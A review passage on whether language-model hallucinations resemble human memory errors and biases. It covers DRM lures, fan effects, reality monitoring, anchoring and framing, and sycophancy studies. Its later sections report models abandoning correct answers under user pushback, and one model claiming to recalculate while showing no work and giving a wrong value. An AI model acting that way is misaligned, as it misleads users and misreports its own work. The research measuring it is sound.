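In late 2025, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots. They asked questions whose answers they could check and trick questions, such as one about the career of a fictional chemist, Dr. Alistair Finch, and his "Finch constant". The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for deceptiveness. Participants agreed in 22.8% of evaluations that the chatbot had often produced false information, and in 43.8% that it had presented false information confidently and misleadingly. To these users, how the chatbots presented errors was a bigger problem than how often they made them. The trick questions were meant to provoke errors, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

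The objection is correct about harm, because a label such as "fact-conflicting" can't predict whether anyone will believe the answer. But a label that depended on the reader would vary between readers, since a pharmacologist might catch the error about Sotorasib and a patient probably wouldn't. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* accepts this variation and rejects agreement between raters as a standard for its scores, because an observer can't supply another person's impression. The scale therefore complements a classification of errors but can't replace one.

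The scale also misses the most successful deception, because someone who believes every false statement will rate the chatbot highly. The paper acknowledges this, and that nobody has yet compared the scores with an objective measure of error. It proposes a study of at least 200 conversations in which experts would also check the facts. If the correlation between users' scores and factual accuracy were below 0.20, the scale would need a new name or a new structure. This commitment is unusually clear, but the study would require the kind of text-based labelling that the paper finds incomplete.

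### Using several labels at once

One could argue that overlap between the categories does no harm. Marín says that a single response can show more than one of his types, and Berberette and colleagues point out overlaps among their own categories. An annotator could judge each label separately instead of choosing one, and would then record that the Sotorasib answer both conflicts with the facts and changes between attempts.

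This works well for labels from different kinds of scheme. An answer can conflict with a document or with the world, and in either case it can stay the same or vary across attempts, so each label adds information. The approach would also end much of the argument over "confabulation", because annotators could record whether the answer varied and whether any attempt was right without using the word.

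Treating each category as a separate question works less well within a single scheme. Kim and colleagues define semantic illusion and confabulation so that no error can be both. Huang and colleagues make "wrong entity" a subtype of factual contradiction, so applying the narrower label also applies the broader one. A leftover category can't be a separate question, because its answer depends entirely on the annotator's answers for the other categories.

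Answers to separate questions can also be closely related. Correlations between the five scores in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. The strongest was between factual accuracy and source reliability, which share about half their variance ($0.72^2\approx0.52$). The paper describes the five scores as related but not redundant, which is fair. Some of the correlation may come from the raters, since a person who catches a chatbot inventing a source may mark it down on everything else. The study also combined results from five chatbots, and differences between them could have raised the correlations.

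Each extra label gives annotators another chance to disagree. Suppose two annotators agree on each of four labels 81% of the time, the rate estimated above for the students, and that their disagreements on different labels are unrelated. They would agree on all four labels for only $0.81^4$, or about 43%, of responses. The figure would be higher if their disagreements tended to fall on the same responses, but a long list of loosely defined labels would still be a poor basis for comparing models. An evaluator would do better to use two or three labels that people have shown they can apply consistently, and to publish the agreement for each.

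## Do models make the memory errors that people make?

A label such as "source amnesia" implies that models make errors under the same conditions as people. Agreement between annotators can't show this, but researchers can test it by giving models tasks from research on human memory. So far, models have mostly resisted the best-known memory illusion, but they confuse facts that share elements, neglect instructions that are still in the prompt, and sometimes attribute their own words to the user. Nearly all of these tasks test memory for text in the prompt, whereas most factual hallucinations involve knowledge stored in the weights.

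### The word-list illusion

The "needle" error comes from the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. A participant studies a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, blanket, snore, nap", in which every word is related to "sleep", a word that isn't on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure. In experiments Roediger and McDermott published in 1995, people recalled the lure for about 55% of lists. The rate is often higher, around 70%, when people only have to say whether a word was on the list.

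The important measure is how far the acceptance rate for lures exceeds the rate for other words that were not on the list, because someone who says "yes" to everything will accept all the lures.

Two papers from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about models. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reported that models share the illusion. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words, made up of eight sets of 15, and tested its recognition. It recognised every word on the list, but it also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other new words. An early version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported that larger models were nearly perfect on a task where people falsely recognise about 70% of lures. The published version no longer includes the word-list task.

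The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Cao and colleagues describe their result as highly consistent with the human effect, although GPT-4.1 accepted about one of the eight lures. At a rate of 70%, a person who studied the same eight sets would accept five or six. Cao and colleagues counted it as a sign of the illusion if a model accepted lures more often than other new words, whereas the early version of the second paper compared the models' accuracy with people's. GPT-4.1 shows a small effect by the first standard and mostly lacks one by the second.

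Other models show no effect. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rejected every lure in Cao's own experiment. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B rejected the lures for 24 published lists. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the newer Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 families in September 2026, and none accepted any lures.

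GPT-4.1's few errors could have several causes. Its list had 120 words, while the September run used lists of eight to ten. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral and Llama had the same 120 words. The prompt may also matter. Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment, and a model trained on articles about this task might imitate a participant who makes the usual mistake. Afendulev and colleagues asked only whether the exact word was in the list. Running GPT-4.1 on short lists with that question would help separate these explanations.

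The fame of the lists could also have the opposite effect, if models have learned from psychology articles that "sleep" is the wrong answer. Afendulev and colleagues found evidence against this in a control where they put the target word into some of the lists. The models then accepted it 97% to 100% of the time, whereas a model that had only memorised "no" would have rejected it.

### Why models usually reject the lure

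The September study also tested what the correct answers depend on. A standard language model keeps a separate record of every token in the prompt and uses a mechanism called attention to look up the relevant records as it generates its answer. The Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models are hybrids that keep both these records and a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each new token. The researchers gave each model a word list, deleted either the records or the summary, then asked about the lure.

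The smallest Qwen3.5 model accepted 87% of lures and 10% of unrelated words when it had only the summary, and none of either when it had only the records. All six models accepted more lures than unrelated words with the summary alone, by 28 to 88 percentage points. With the records alone, the difference was 0 to 21 points. The summary seems to preserve what the list was about but not exactly which words were in it.

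A second test used words that combined parts of two words in the list, such as "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight". People sometimes falsely remember such combinations. When the smallest Qwen3.5 model had only the summary, it accepted 32% of them, compared with 18% or 5% when only one of the two parts had appeared in the list.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state it never encountered in training, so the damage itself could cause some of these errors. One of the Falcon models accepted many unrelated words after either deletion. However, damage alone wouldn't explain why most of the models accepted "sleep" so much more often than an unrelated word.

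Software that stores only the meanings of words also produces the illusion. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes a memory system that stores words as embeddings and accepts any word whose embedding is similar enough to those of the studied words. With a cut-off strict enough to reject every unrelated word, the system still accepted 58.3% of lures, which the paper compares with about 55% in people.

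That close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 58.3% represents 14 lures from 24 lists, so one lure more or fewer would change it by about four points. The 55% also comes from a recall test, whereas the software did a recognition test. Barman and colleagues got the same 58.3% from one embedding system but 20.8%, or five lures, from another. Such systems seem generally prone to the illusion, but its size depends on the encoder and the cut-off.

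Barman and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the tendency. Suppose a system scores words with a function *f* that is linear in the embedding, and the lure *c* lies exactly at a weighted average of the studied words $x_i$, with weights $a_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

$$f(c)=\sum_i a_i f(x_i)\ge \min_i f(x_i)$$

If a lure's score is the average of the studied words' scores, it can't be below the lowest of them, so any cut-off that accepts every studied word also accepts the lure. Real lures are close to that average but not exactly at it, and the better-matching system still rejected ten of them, so the argument explains only why systems tend to accept lures.

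These results fit psychologists' distinction between verbatim memory, which preserves exact wording, and gist memory, which preserves meaning. When people's verbatim memory of a list is weak, they rely on the gist, and "sleep" fits the gist. An intact model has something like the gist but can also look up the wording. If this explanation is right, the illusion should return when the wording is no longer available, for example after software replaces a long conversation with a summary.

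### Facts that share elements

Models are more like people when they have to remember which things go together. Suppose someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church and the doctor is in the church. The fan of an item is the number of learned facts that include it, so the lawyer has a fan of two. People show a fan effect, which means they take longer to recognise facts about items with a higher fan, and in some experiments they also make more mistakes.

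ACT-R, a leading theory of human memory, explains the effect with a quantity called activation, which measures how available a fact is:

$$A_i=B_i+\sum_j W_jS_{ji},\qquad S_{ji}=S-\ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of fact *i*, and $B_i$ is its starting level. Each cue *j*, such as "lawyer" or "church", adds activation according to its weight $W_j$ and the strength of its link to the fact, $S_{ji}$. This strength is at most *S* and falls as the cue's fan rises. A fan of two lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69, and a fan of 20 by about 3.0. The theory therefore predicts that a high fan weakens memory for the facts a person has learned.

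Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 32 facts about people and places, then tested it on those facts and on foils that recombined the same people and places. Accuracy fell from 99.1% when every item had a fan of one to 91.5% when every item had a fan of two.

A larger follow-up experiment used invented names for objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. Each of the five runs had 980 facts to learn and 1,960 test questions. GPT-4.1 recognised 97.0% of the learned facts at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20, but its rate of false alarms, in which it accepted a false combination of familiar items, rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

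The researchers also scored how strongly the model favoured "old" (a learned fact) over "new" on each question, by subtracting the logarithms of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\log P_{\text{old}}-\log P_{\text{new}}$$

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. The average score for foils rose from about −4.7 at fan 1 to about 0 at fan 20. For learned facts it rose from 6.6 to 8.3, although the ACT-R formula predicts a fall. Cao and colleagues think global-matching theories fit better. In these theories, a question feels familiar in proportion to its total overlap with everything learned, so a false pair gains familiarity each time either of its parts appears in a fact.

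One of the two human experiments used for comparison showed the same pattern. False alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, but recognition of the learned facts did not fall consistently. In the other experiment, false alarms rose from 3% at fan 1 to 7% at fan 2, and recognition also fell, from 98% to 90%.

The figures for the highest fans should be read with some caution. At each fan level, the experiment used 20 objects and 20 locations, which make only 400 different pairs. At fan 20, the 400 learned facts would use up every pair, so the foils can't have been new combinations of the same items. If any foil repeated a learned fact, a correct "old" would have counted as a false alarm. This problem doesn't affect low fans, and false alarms had already begun to increase at fan 3.

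False alarms also increased during the test, from 12.7% in the first group of questions to 64.9% in the last. All the questions were in one conversation, so by the end the prompt contained nearly 2,000 earlier questions, half of them about false pairs. The researchers mixed the fan levels at random, so this increase doesn't explain the fan effect. But it suggests that false alarms are more likely in a long conversation about the same few people and places, because each mention makes a false combination look more familiar.

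### List length, order and nonsense words

Three other results from the same paper are weaker evidence of likeness to people than its summary suggests. In the first, GPT-4.1's accuracy declined, with some fluctuations, as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts. A longer list reliably hurts people's recall, but its effect on recognition becomes small or disappears in well-controlled experiments, as Cao and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper. The model's task was recognition, so its decline is closer to a difference from people than a likeness, although the paper counts it as a parallel.

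GPT-4.1 recognised every word in lists of 12 words, so its accuracy did not vary with a word's position. People who recall a list tend to do best on the first and last words, which gives a U-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against position. The curve is flatter when people recognise words instead of recalling them. A fairer test would be hard enough for the model to make some errors. Other researchers have found that models use information in the middle of long prompts less well, which suggests that position does have an effect when there is more text.

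The model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 96.8%, when the researchers replaced the people, the places or both with nonsense words. People also remember nonsense words less well than real ones, and they show the same combination of fewer correct recognitions and more false alarms.

### Instructions that go unused

A model can fail to use text that is in its prompt. De Langis and colleagues asked six open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, to repeat strings of digits. People can repeat about seven. The models repeated 50 almost perfectly, but when they had to reverse 15 digits, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%.

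The models did even worse on a card-sorting task, in which the player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. With instructions like those people receive, the six models sorted 12% to 32% correctly, even though all the feedback they needed was in the conversation. Choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33%.

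Psychologists call forgetting to do something at the right moment a failure of prospective memory. For example, a person who means to post a letter on the way home may walk past the postbox while thinking about work. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for a similar failure in three models by adding other tasks to prompts that asked for writing in a particular format, such as all capitals or a set closing phrase. The table gives the share of responses that followed the format.

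| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems, with a reminder | 92.6% | 100.0% | 98.1% |

The models most often missed instructions about the end or overall structure of a response. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a set phrase fell by 50 points. The models mostly still followed instructions to avoid commas or certain words. Mittal compares this to how people find it harder to remember a delayed action than a rule they apply continuously. But the prompts allow another explanation. If a user asks for an essay that ends with a set phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem, the model might reasonably put the phrase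 at the end of the essay and solve the problem afterwards. An automatic checker that looks for the phrase at the end of the whole response would count that as forgetting.

The reminder told the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. It looks very effective in the last row of the table, but the prompts with the reminder also put the instruction under a heading in capitals and left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do. With one added trivia question, for example, the average response was 248 tokens long in the reminder version and 558 in the other.

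In a further experiment with one to five formatting instructions, Mittal varied the reminder sentence separately. It raised the success rate by an average of only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts, so a few responses could produce swings of that size. Repeating an instruction takes little effort and may help, but the other changes probably account for much of the large gains in the table.

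Mittal suggests that the added task competes with the instruction for influence over the model's output, but did not examine the models' internals to test this. Whatever the cause, the model still has the instruction, so the failure is more like absent-mindedness than a faded memory. Huang and colleagues would call this failure instruction inconsistency, though a response in the wrong format may contain nothing false.

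### Telling generated words from given ones

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of this ability in people for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. The model then had to say whether the second word was its own or the user's.

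When the question came straight after the pair, every model identified its own words perfectly. Results for the user's words varied, partly because some models copied them incorrectly. The smallest Gemma model did this in 63% of trials when it had to do everything in one response. If a model replaces the user's word with another, it is no longer clear where the word came from. This problem doesn't usually arise in human experiments, because the experimenter controls what the participant sees.

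In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. On average, they correctly attributed 76.3% of the user's words but only 38.5% of their own, so they credited most of their own words to the user. The average of the two figures is 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B did much better. With 10 pairs, it scored about 2.0 on a standard measure of discrimination, which corresponds to about 84% correct for a judge with no preference for either answer.

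People make the same kind of mistake on similar word pairs. They often report that they saw a word they had only imagined, although their overall accuracy is well above chance. People make this mistake more often when the paired words are closely related, because the second word comes to mind so easily that they think they saw it. In the models, however, relatedness had almost no effect on source judgements, and in the first experiment it slightly reduced copying errors.

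Telling the models whether each answer was right left their overall accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rose to 56.7% for their own words and fell to 56.5% for the user's words. The smallest Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate with the shorter list, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Copying errors also became more common.

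Ranjan and colleagues interpret the results through the source-monitoring framework. The comparison is imperfect because a chat transcript, unlike a human memory, normally marks who wrote each turn, so the answer was in the text as long as that text was still in the prompt. The researchers left the software's limit on prompt length at its default. If any conversations exceeded that limit, the model would have lost the earliest pairs and could only have guessed about them. Checking the length of each conversation would show whether this happened.

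A model that attributes its own earlier guess to the user may then treat the guess as an established fact. The experiment used single words, so it doesn't show how often this happens with whole claims.

### Which of Schacter's sins have a counterpart

The experiments cover Schacter's seven sins unevenly.

| Sin | Closest test on models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transience | Repeating digits, recognising facts in a growing conversation | Fails: text in the prompt does not fade, though false alarms increase |
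| Absent-mindedness | Following a format while doing other tasks | Partial counterpart |
| Blocking | Recalling stored facts with and without reasoning | Possible counterpart, but no matched test on people |
| Misattribution | Word lists, recombined facts, generated and given words | Mostly fails for word lists, holds for the other two |
| Suggestibility | None of these memory tasks | Untested here |
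| Bias | None of these memory tasks | Untested here |
| Persistence | None of these memory tasks | Untested here |

The evidence for blocking comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which reports failures of recall that resemble having a name on the tip of the tongue. However, a person in that state usually knows they can't recall the name, whereas a model may give a wrong name without any sign of difficulty.

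Bias in Schacter's sense would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could ask a model for an estimate, tell it the true figure, and later ask what its first estimate was. People tend to remember their estimate as closer to the true figure than it was. A model could look up the exact number in the conversation, so it might well show no bias until the conversation became very long.

### The prompt and the weights

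Most of these tests are limited because the answer is in the prompt. A model asked whether "sleep" was on a list can check the list, but a model asked for the target of Sotorasib without any document must rely on its weights. De Langis and colleagues draw the same distinction, treating facts learned in training as long-term memory and text in the prompt as something closer to working memory. Their digit tests don't measure how reliably a model has stored the name of a drug target.

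Resisting the word-list illusion in the prompt therefore doesn't show that a model resists similar errors in its stored knowledge. For example, articles about the Nobel Prize in Literature often mention Haruki Murakami as a favourite, but he isn't on the list of winners. A model that names him as the 2023 laureate may be making much the same error as a person in the DRM task who remembers "sleep" from a list of related words that didn't include it. Cheang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence for this, having identified associated errors such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, but they did not test people on the same questions or vary the strength of the associations.

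Stored facts may also interfere with each other. Barman and colleagues grouped 14,267 factual questions by how many similar facts each one had. Qwen2.5 7B answered 25.7% correctly when there were 50 to 200 similar facts and 11.3% when there were more than 1,000. It answered every question correctly when there were fewer than 50, which is so far above the other results that this group was probably small or unusual. The pattern resembles the fan effect, but the researchers did not vary the number of similar facts themselves. Questions with many similar facts could be harder for other reasons, such as being about less famous people.

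The prompt experiments are more directly relevant to faithfulness. A summariser has the source document in its prompt, much as the models in these tests had the list. The fan results suggest that a summariser could attribute one company's revenue to another when a long report mentions both many times, even though every number in the summary appears somewhere in the report. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt could create the same risk.

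To test stored knowledge properly, experimenters would have to control what the model learns. They could train it on invented facts, give some of the people and places in those facts a higher fan than others, and then ask about the facts without supplying the text. Human participants could learn the same facts a few days before their test, so they too would have to answer from long-term memory. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, proposed a related study that would give people and models misleading or ambiguous cues about things they already know. They predict that models will confabulate more when the prompt is vague, and they plan to measure people's accuracy and reaction times on parallel tasks.

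## Do models share human biases of judgement and suggestion?

Memory errors are fairly easy to score, because the experimenter knows what was on the list. Judgements are harder to score, because nobody can look up, for example, the right share of a budget to spend on advertising. Researchers therefore ask the question twice, change something that should make no difference, and see whether the answer changes. They can test for suggestion in the same way, by varying a remark from the user. Suggestion is closer to hallucination than most biases of judgement are, because a model that gives way to a wrong remark produces a false statement.

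### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a large set of such pairs. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on promoting a service on social media. The control prompt offers eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds a question before the options: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Software picked the 87 at random, so it is irrelevant to the decision.

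Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused some of these pairs and scored each with

$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average option numbers over ten control answers and ten treatment answers, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. Suppose the answers average option 5.0 (a 40% allocation) without the anchor and option 6.6 (56%) with it. Then

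$$s=1\times\frac{6.6-5.0}{11-1}=0.16$$

The irrelevant number moved the answer by 16% of the scale, about the average Kraishan found for anchoring. Neither answer, 40% or 56%, is a false statement.

A model can score near zero for bias without having sound judgement. The smallest Llama model that Malberg and colleagues tested seemed surprisingly unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of tests.

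### Which biases appear, and in which direction

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of the models. On average, most of the biases went in the same direction as in humans. Kraishan tested seven newer models on six biases, using five pairs for each, with very different results. The table shows three biases that both studies covered. Framing means changing an answer when the same facts are presented as a gain instead of a loss, and loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.

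| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Framing | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.59 |

The signs of the effects should be comparable, but the effect sizes aren't, because Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers rather than by the length of the scale. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have pushed them past neutrality, but calls only the framing reversal reliable, since results varied a good deal across the five loss-aversion pairs.

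The apparent reversal of biases in new models may come from a difference in sign between two formulas. In its most common form, the formula that Malberg and colleagues published subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Both then multiply the difference by the benchmark's *k*, so a human-like framing effect would come out negative in Kraishan's results unless Kraishan also reversed *k*. Anchoring might be unaffected if the benchmark scores it by distance from the anchor, which the general version of the formula allows. Concluding that new models have reversed biases is premature until someone has checked this.

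Kraishan's other main result, which doesn't depend on the sign, is that reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering, shifted slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the difference (0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07) could easily be chance. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shift either, but the range tested was narrow, since GPT-5.1 averaged under 120 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan requested. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five pairs, by an average of 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect.

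The evidence on whether stronger models are less biased is mixed. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and either size or general ability. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models and found less bias in larger ones, with most of the improvement below 32 billion parameters. The share of biased answers ranged from 57.3% for a very small Qwen model to 17.8% for o4-mini. Reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of their size but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

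Those percentages should be treated with some caution. Knipper and colleagues counted answers they had classed as biased instead of measuring a shift from a control, so a model that picked options at random would often look biased. Some of the classifications are also debatable. In one example, a person in overalls and a person in dress clothes are an electrician and a therapist, and guessing that the therapist is in dress clothes counts as bias. But clothing is some evidence of occupation, so the guess is reasonable if the model doesn't overstate its confidence.

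A model's training data may include descriptions of the classic experiments, just as it may include the word lists used to test memory, and this could make the model's answers more or less biased. Malberg and colleagues reduced this risk by having GPT-4o write 200 new management scenarios, and Knipper and colleagues by having psychologists write 220. New wording doesn't remove the risk entirely, since a question about "more than 87%" is still a recognisable anchor. Measuring the distortion would require giving the same models textbook items and new items with identical structure. None of these three studies did this, and the size of the distortion is unknown.

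### Tracing biases to training

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether biases come from pretraining on general text or from later fine-tuning on instructions. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, running each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. They then scored each resulting model on 32 biases. If fine-tuning creates biases, models that share an instruction dataset should have similar scores across the 32 biases.

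Models that shared a pretrained base were more alike than models that shared instruction data. On a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both groupings are loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning still had a large effect. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base model even when fine-tuned on the other model's data. So the base model seems to determine the direction of a bias, and fine-tuning makes it appear. However, OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in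 the text they learned from, and Itzhak and colleagues leave open which difference is responsible.

### Leading questions and eyewitnesses

In the classic experiment on suggestion, Loftus and Palmer (1974, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Estimates averaged 40.5 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted".

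This could have been a bias in answering. A witness who can't decide between 30 and 40 may choose based on the verb without remembering anything differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment in which the students returned a week later and answered whether they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film. Of those who had heard "smashed", 16 of 50 said yes, compared with 7 of 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of 50 in a control group that had not been asked about speed. The verb had apparently changed what some people remembered, but since 12% of the control group also reported glass, it probably didn't cause all of the false reports.

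### Dropping a correct answer under challenge

In the usual test of suggestion on models, the user asks a question, the model answers, and the user objects. If the model gives way, AI researchers call it sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots in earlier studies dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

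A model that changes its answer after pushback may be abandoning a correct answer or correcting a wrong one, so the better studies report how often each happens. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used four kinds of pushback, including appeals to authority and emotion.

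| Study | Model | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Qwen3 4B, replies up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Lee | Qwen3 4B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Lee | OLMo-2 7B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | A small Qwen model | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | A small Llama model | 43.1% | 14.0% |

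Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the rate of correction and *k* the rate of dropping correct answers (not the *k* in the bias score), accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

This is positive only when *a* is below the break-even point, $c/(c+k)$. With long replies, Qwen3 4B started at 66%, below its break-even point of 76%, and gained 5.7 points. On an easier set of questions, OLMo-2 started at 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, a loss small enough to be noise.

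Lee concludes that short replies hide self-correction. But the models had to give their first answer as a single letter and could reason only after the challenge. Much of the improvement might have come from the reasoning alone. A control in which the user asks the model to think again, without objecting, would show how much the objection contributed. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that with short factual answers, empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions got them to correct wrong ones. That makes sense if a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a name it never stored.

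Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used the same kind of control as Loftus and Palmer. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, measured how often the model changed its answer in each case, and took the difference. They tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly on short stories in which the model had to judge whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable.

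The results depended heavily on what the user wrote. When the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. A mild objection that named no alternative added only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the objection. Neither shifted Opus 5's verdicts. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A model's sycophancy rate therefore means little without the exact wording of the challenge.

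Six of the models also did arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. In these problems, a change of answer is either a correction or a new error. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly did not redo it. In one case, Haiku had worked through 54 rounds correctly, but when the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value. Most people would call that value a hallucination, and the control shows that the user's remark caused it.

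### When giving way begins

Many researchers blame sycophancy on fine-tuning with human ratings, since raters may prefer agreement. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They separate how firmly a model held its answer from how hard a remark pushed it. Before any remark, the gap between the model's answer $\hat a$ and another option *x* is

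$$\text{gap}_0=\log p_0(\hat a)-\log p_0(x)$$

The push is the amount by which a remark such as "I think the answer is B" reduces the gap between the log probabilities of the model's own answer and B. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69, and a smaller push won't change its answer to B. One model can therefore change its answer less often than another just because it started out more confident.

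Before fine-tuning, models already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when it was attributed to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. But they mostly kept their answers when the user objected without naming an alternative. Every fine-tuned version dropped its answer more often than its base model did.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints of 30 models and reached a different conclusion. In most of the models, both kinds of yielding were present before fine-tuning, which then raised or lowered the average modestly. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Yao and colleagues let a model answer factual questions and looked at the answers it got right. Huang and Cai used moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so a model that yielded was abandoning a position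 it might never have taken.

Models can now also be trained on text resembling conversations with an assistant before fine-tuning begins. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding to an opposing opinion more than doubled within 2,000 steps when developers added text containing instructions to the later part of pretraining. Fine-tuning still seems to determine *which* questions a model yields on, since models fine-tuned from the same base yielded on different ones.

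### Questions with a false premise

A user can also mislead a model by building a mistake into the question, as the Moses question does with people. The best questions for testing this in models are ones that real users asked in good faith. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 such questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half with a false premise and half without.

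Five models answered sound questions and false-premise questions with equal fluency. Their confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two apart (AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58), so a monitor that relies on it would miss most false-premise questions. Asking the models directly about the premise helped only a little. On average, Qwen2.5 7B scored the validity of the premise at 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones.

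These figures show that models failed to notice the false premise, which isn't quite the same as accepting it, because an answer can be useful without repeating the mistake. Ravichander and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance when they asked models for references to support false claims, but they used models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. This resembles the effect of using "smashed" instead of "hit", though the wording changed a later report in the human experiment and changes the immediate answer here. A closer parallel would be to describe a crash to a model, vary the verb in a question about speed, and ask about broken glass much later, after software had removed the description from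 the prompt.

### How much hallucination is due to bias?

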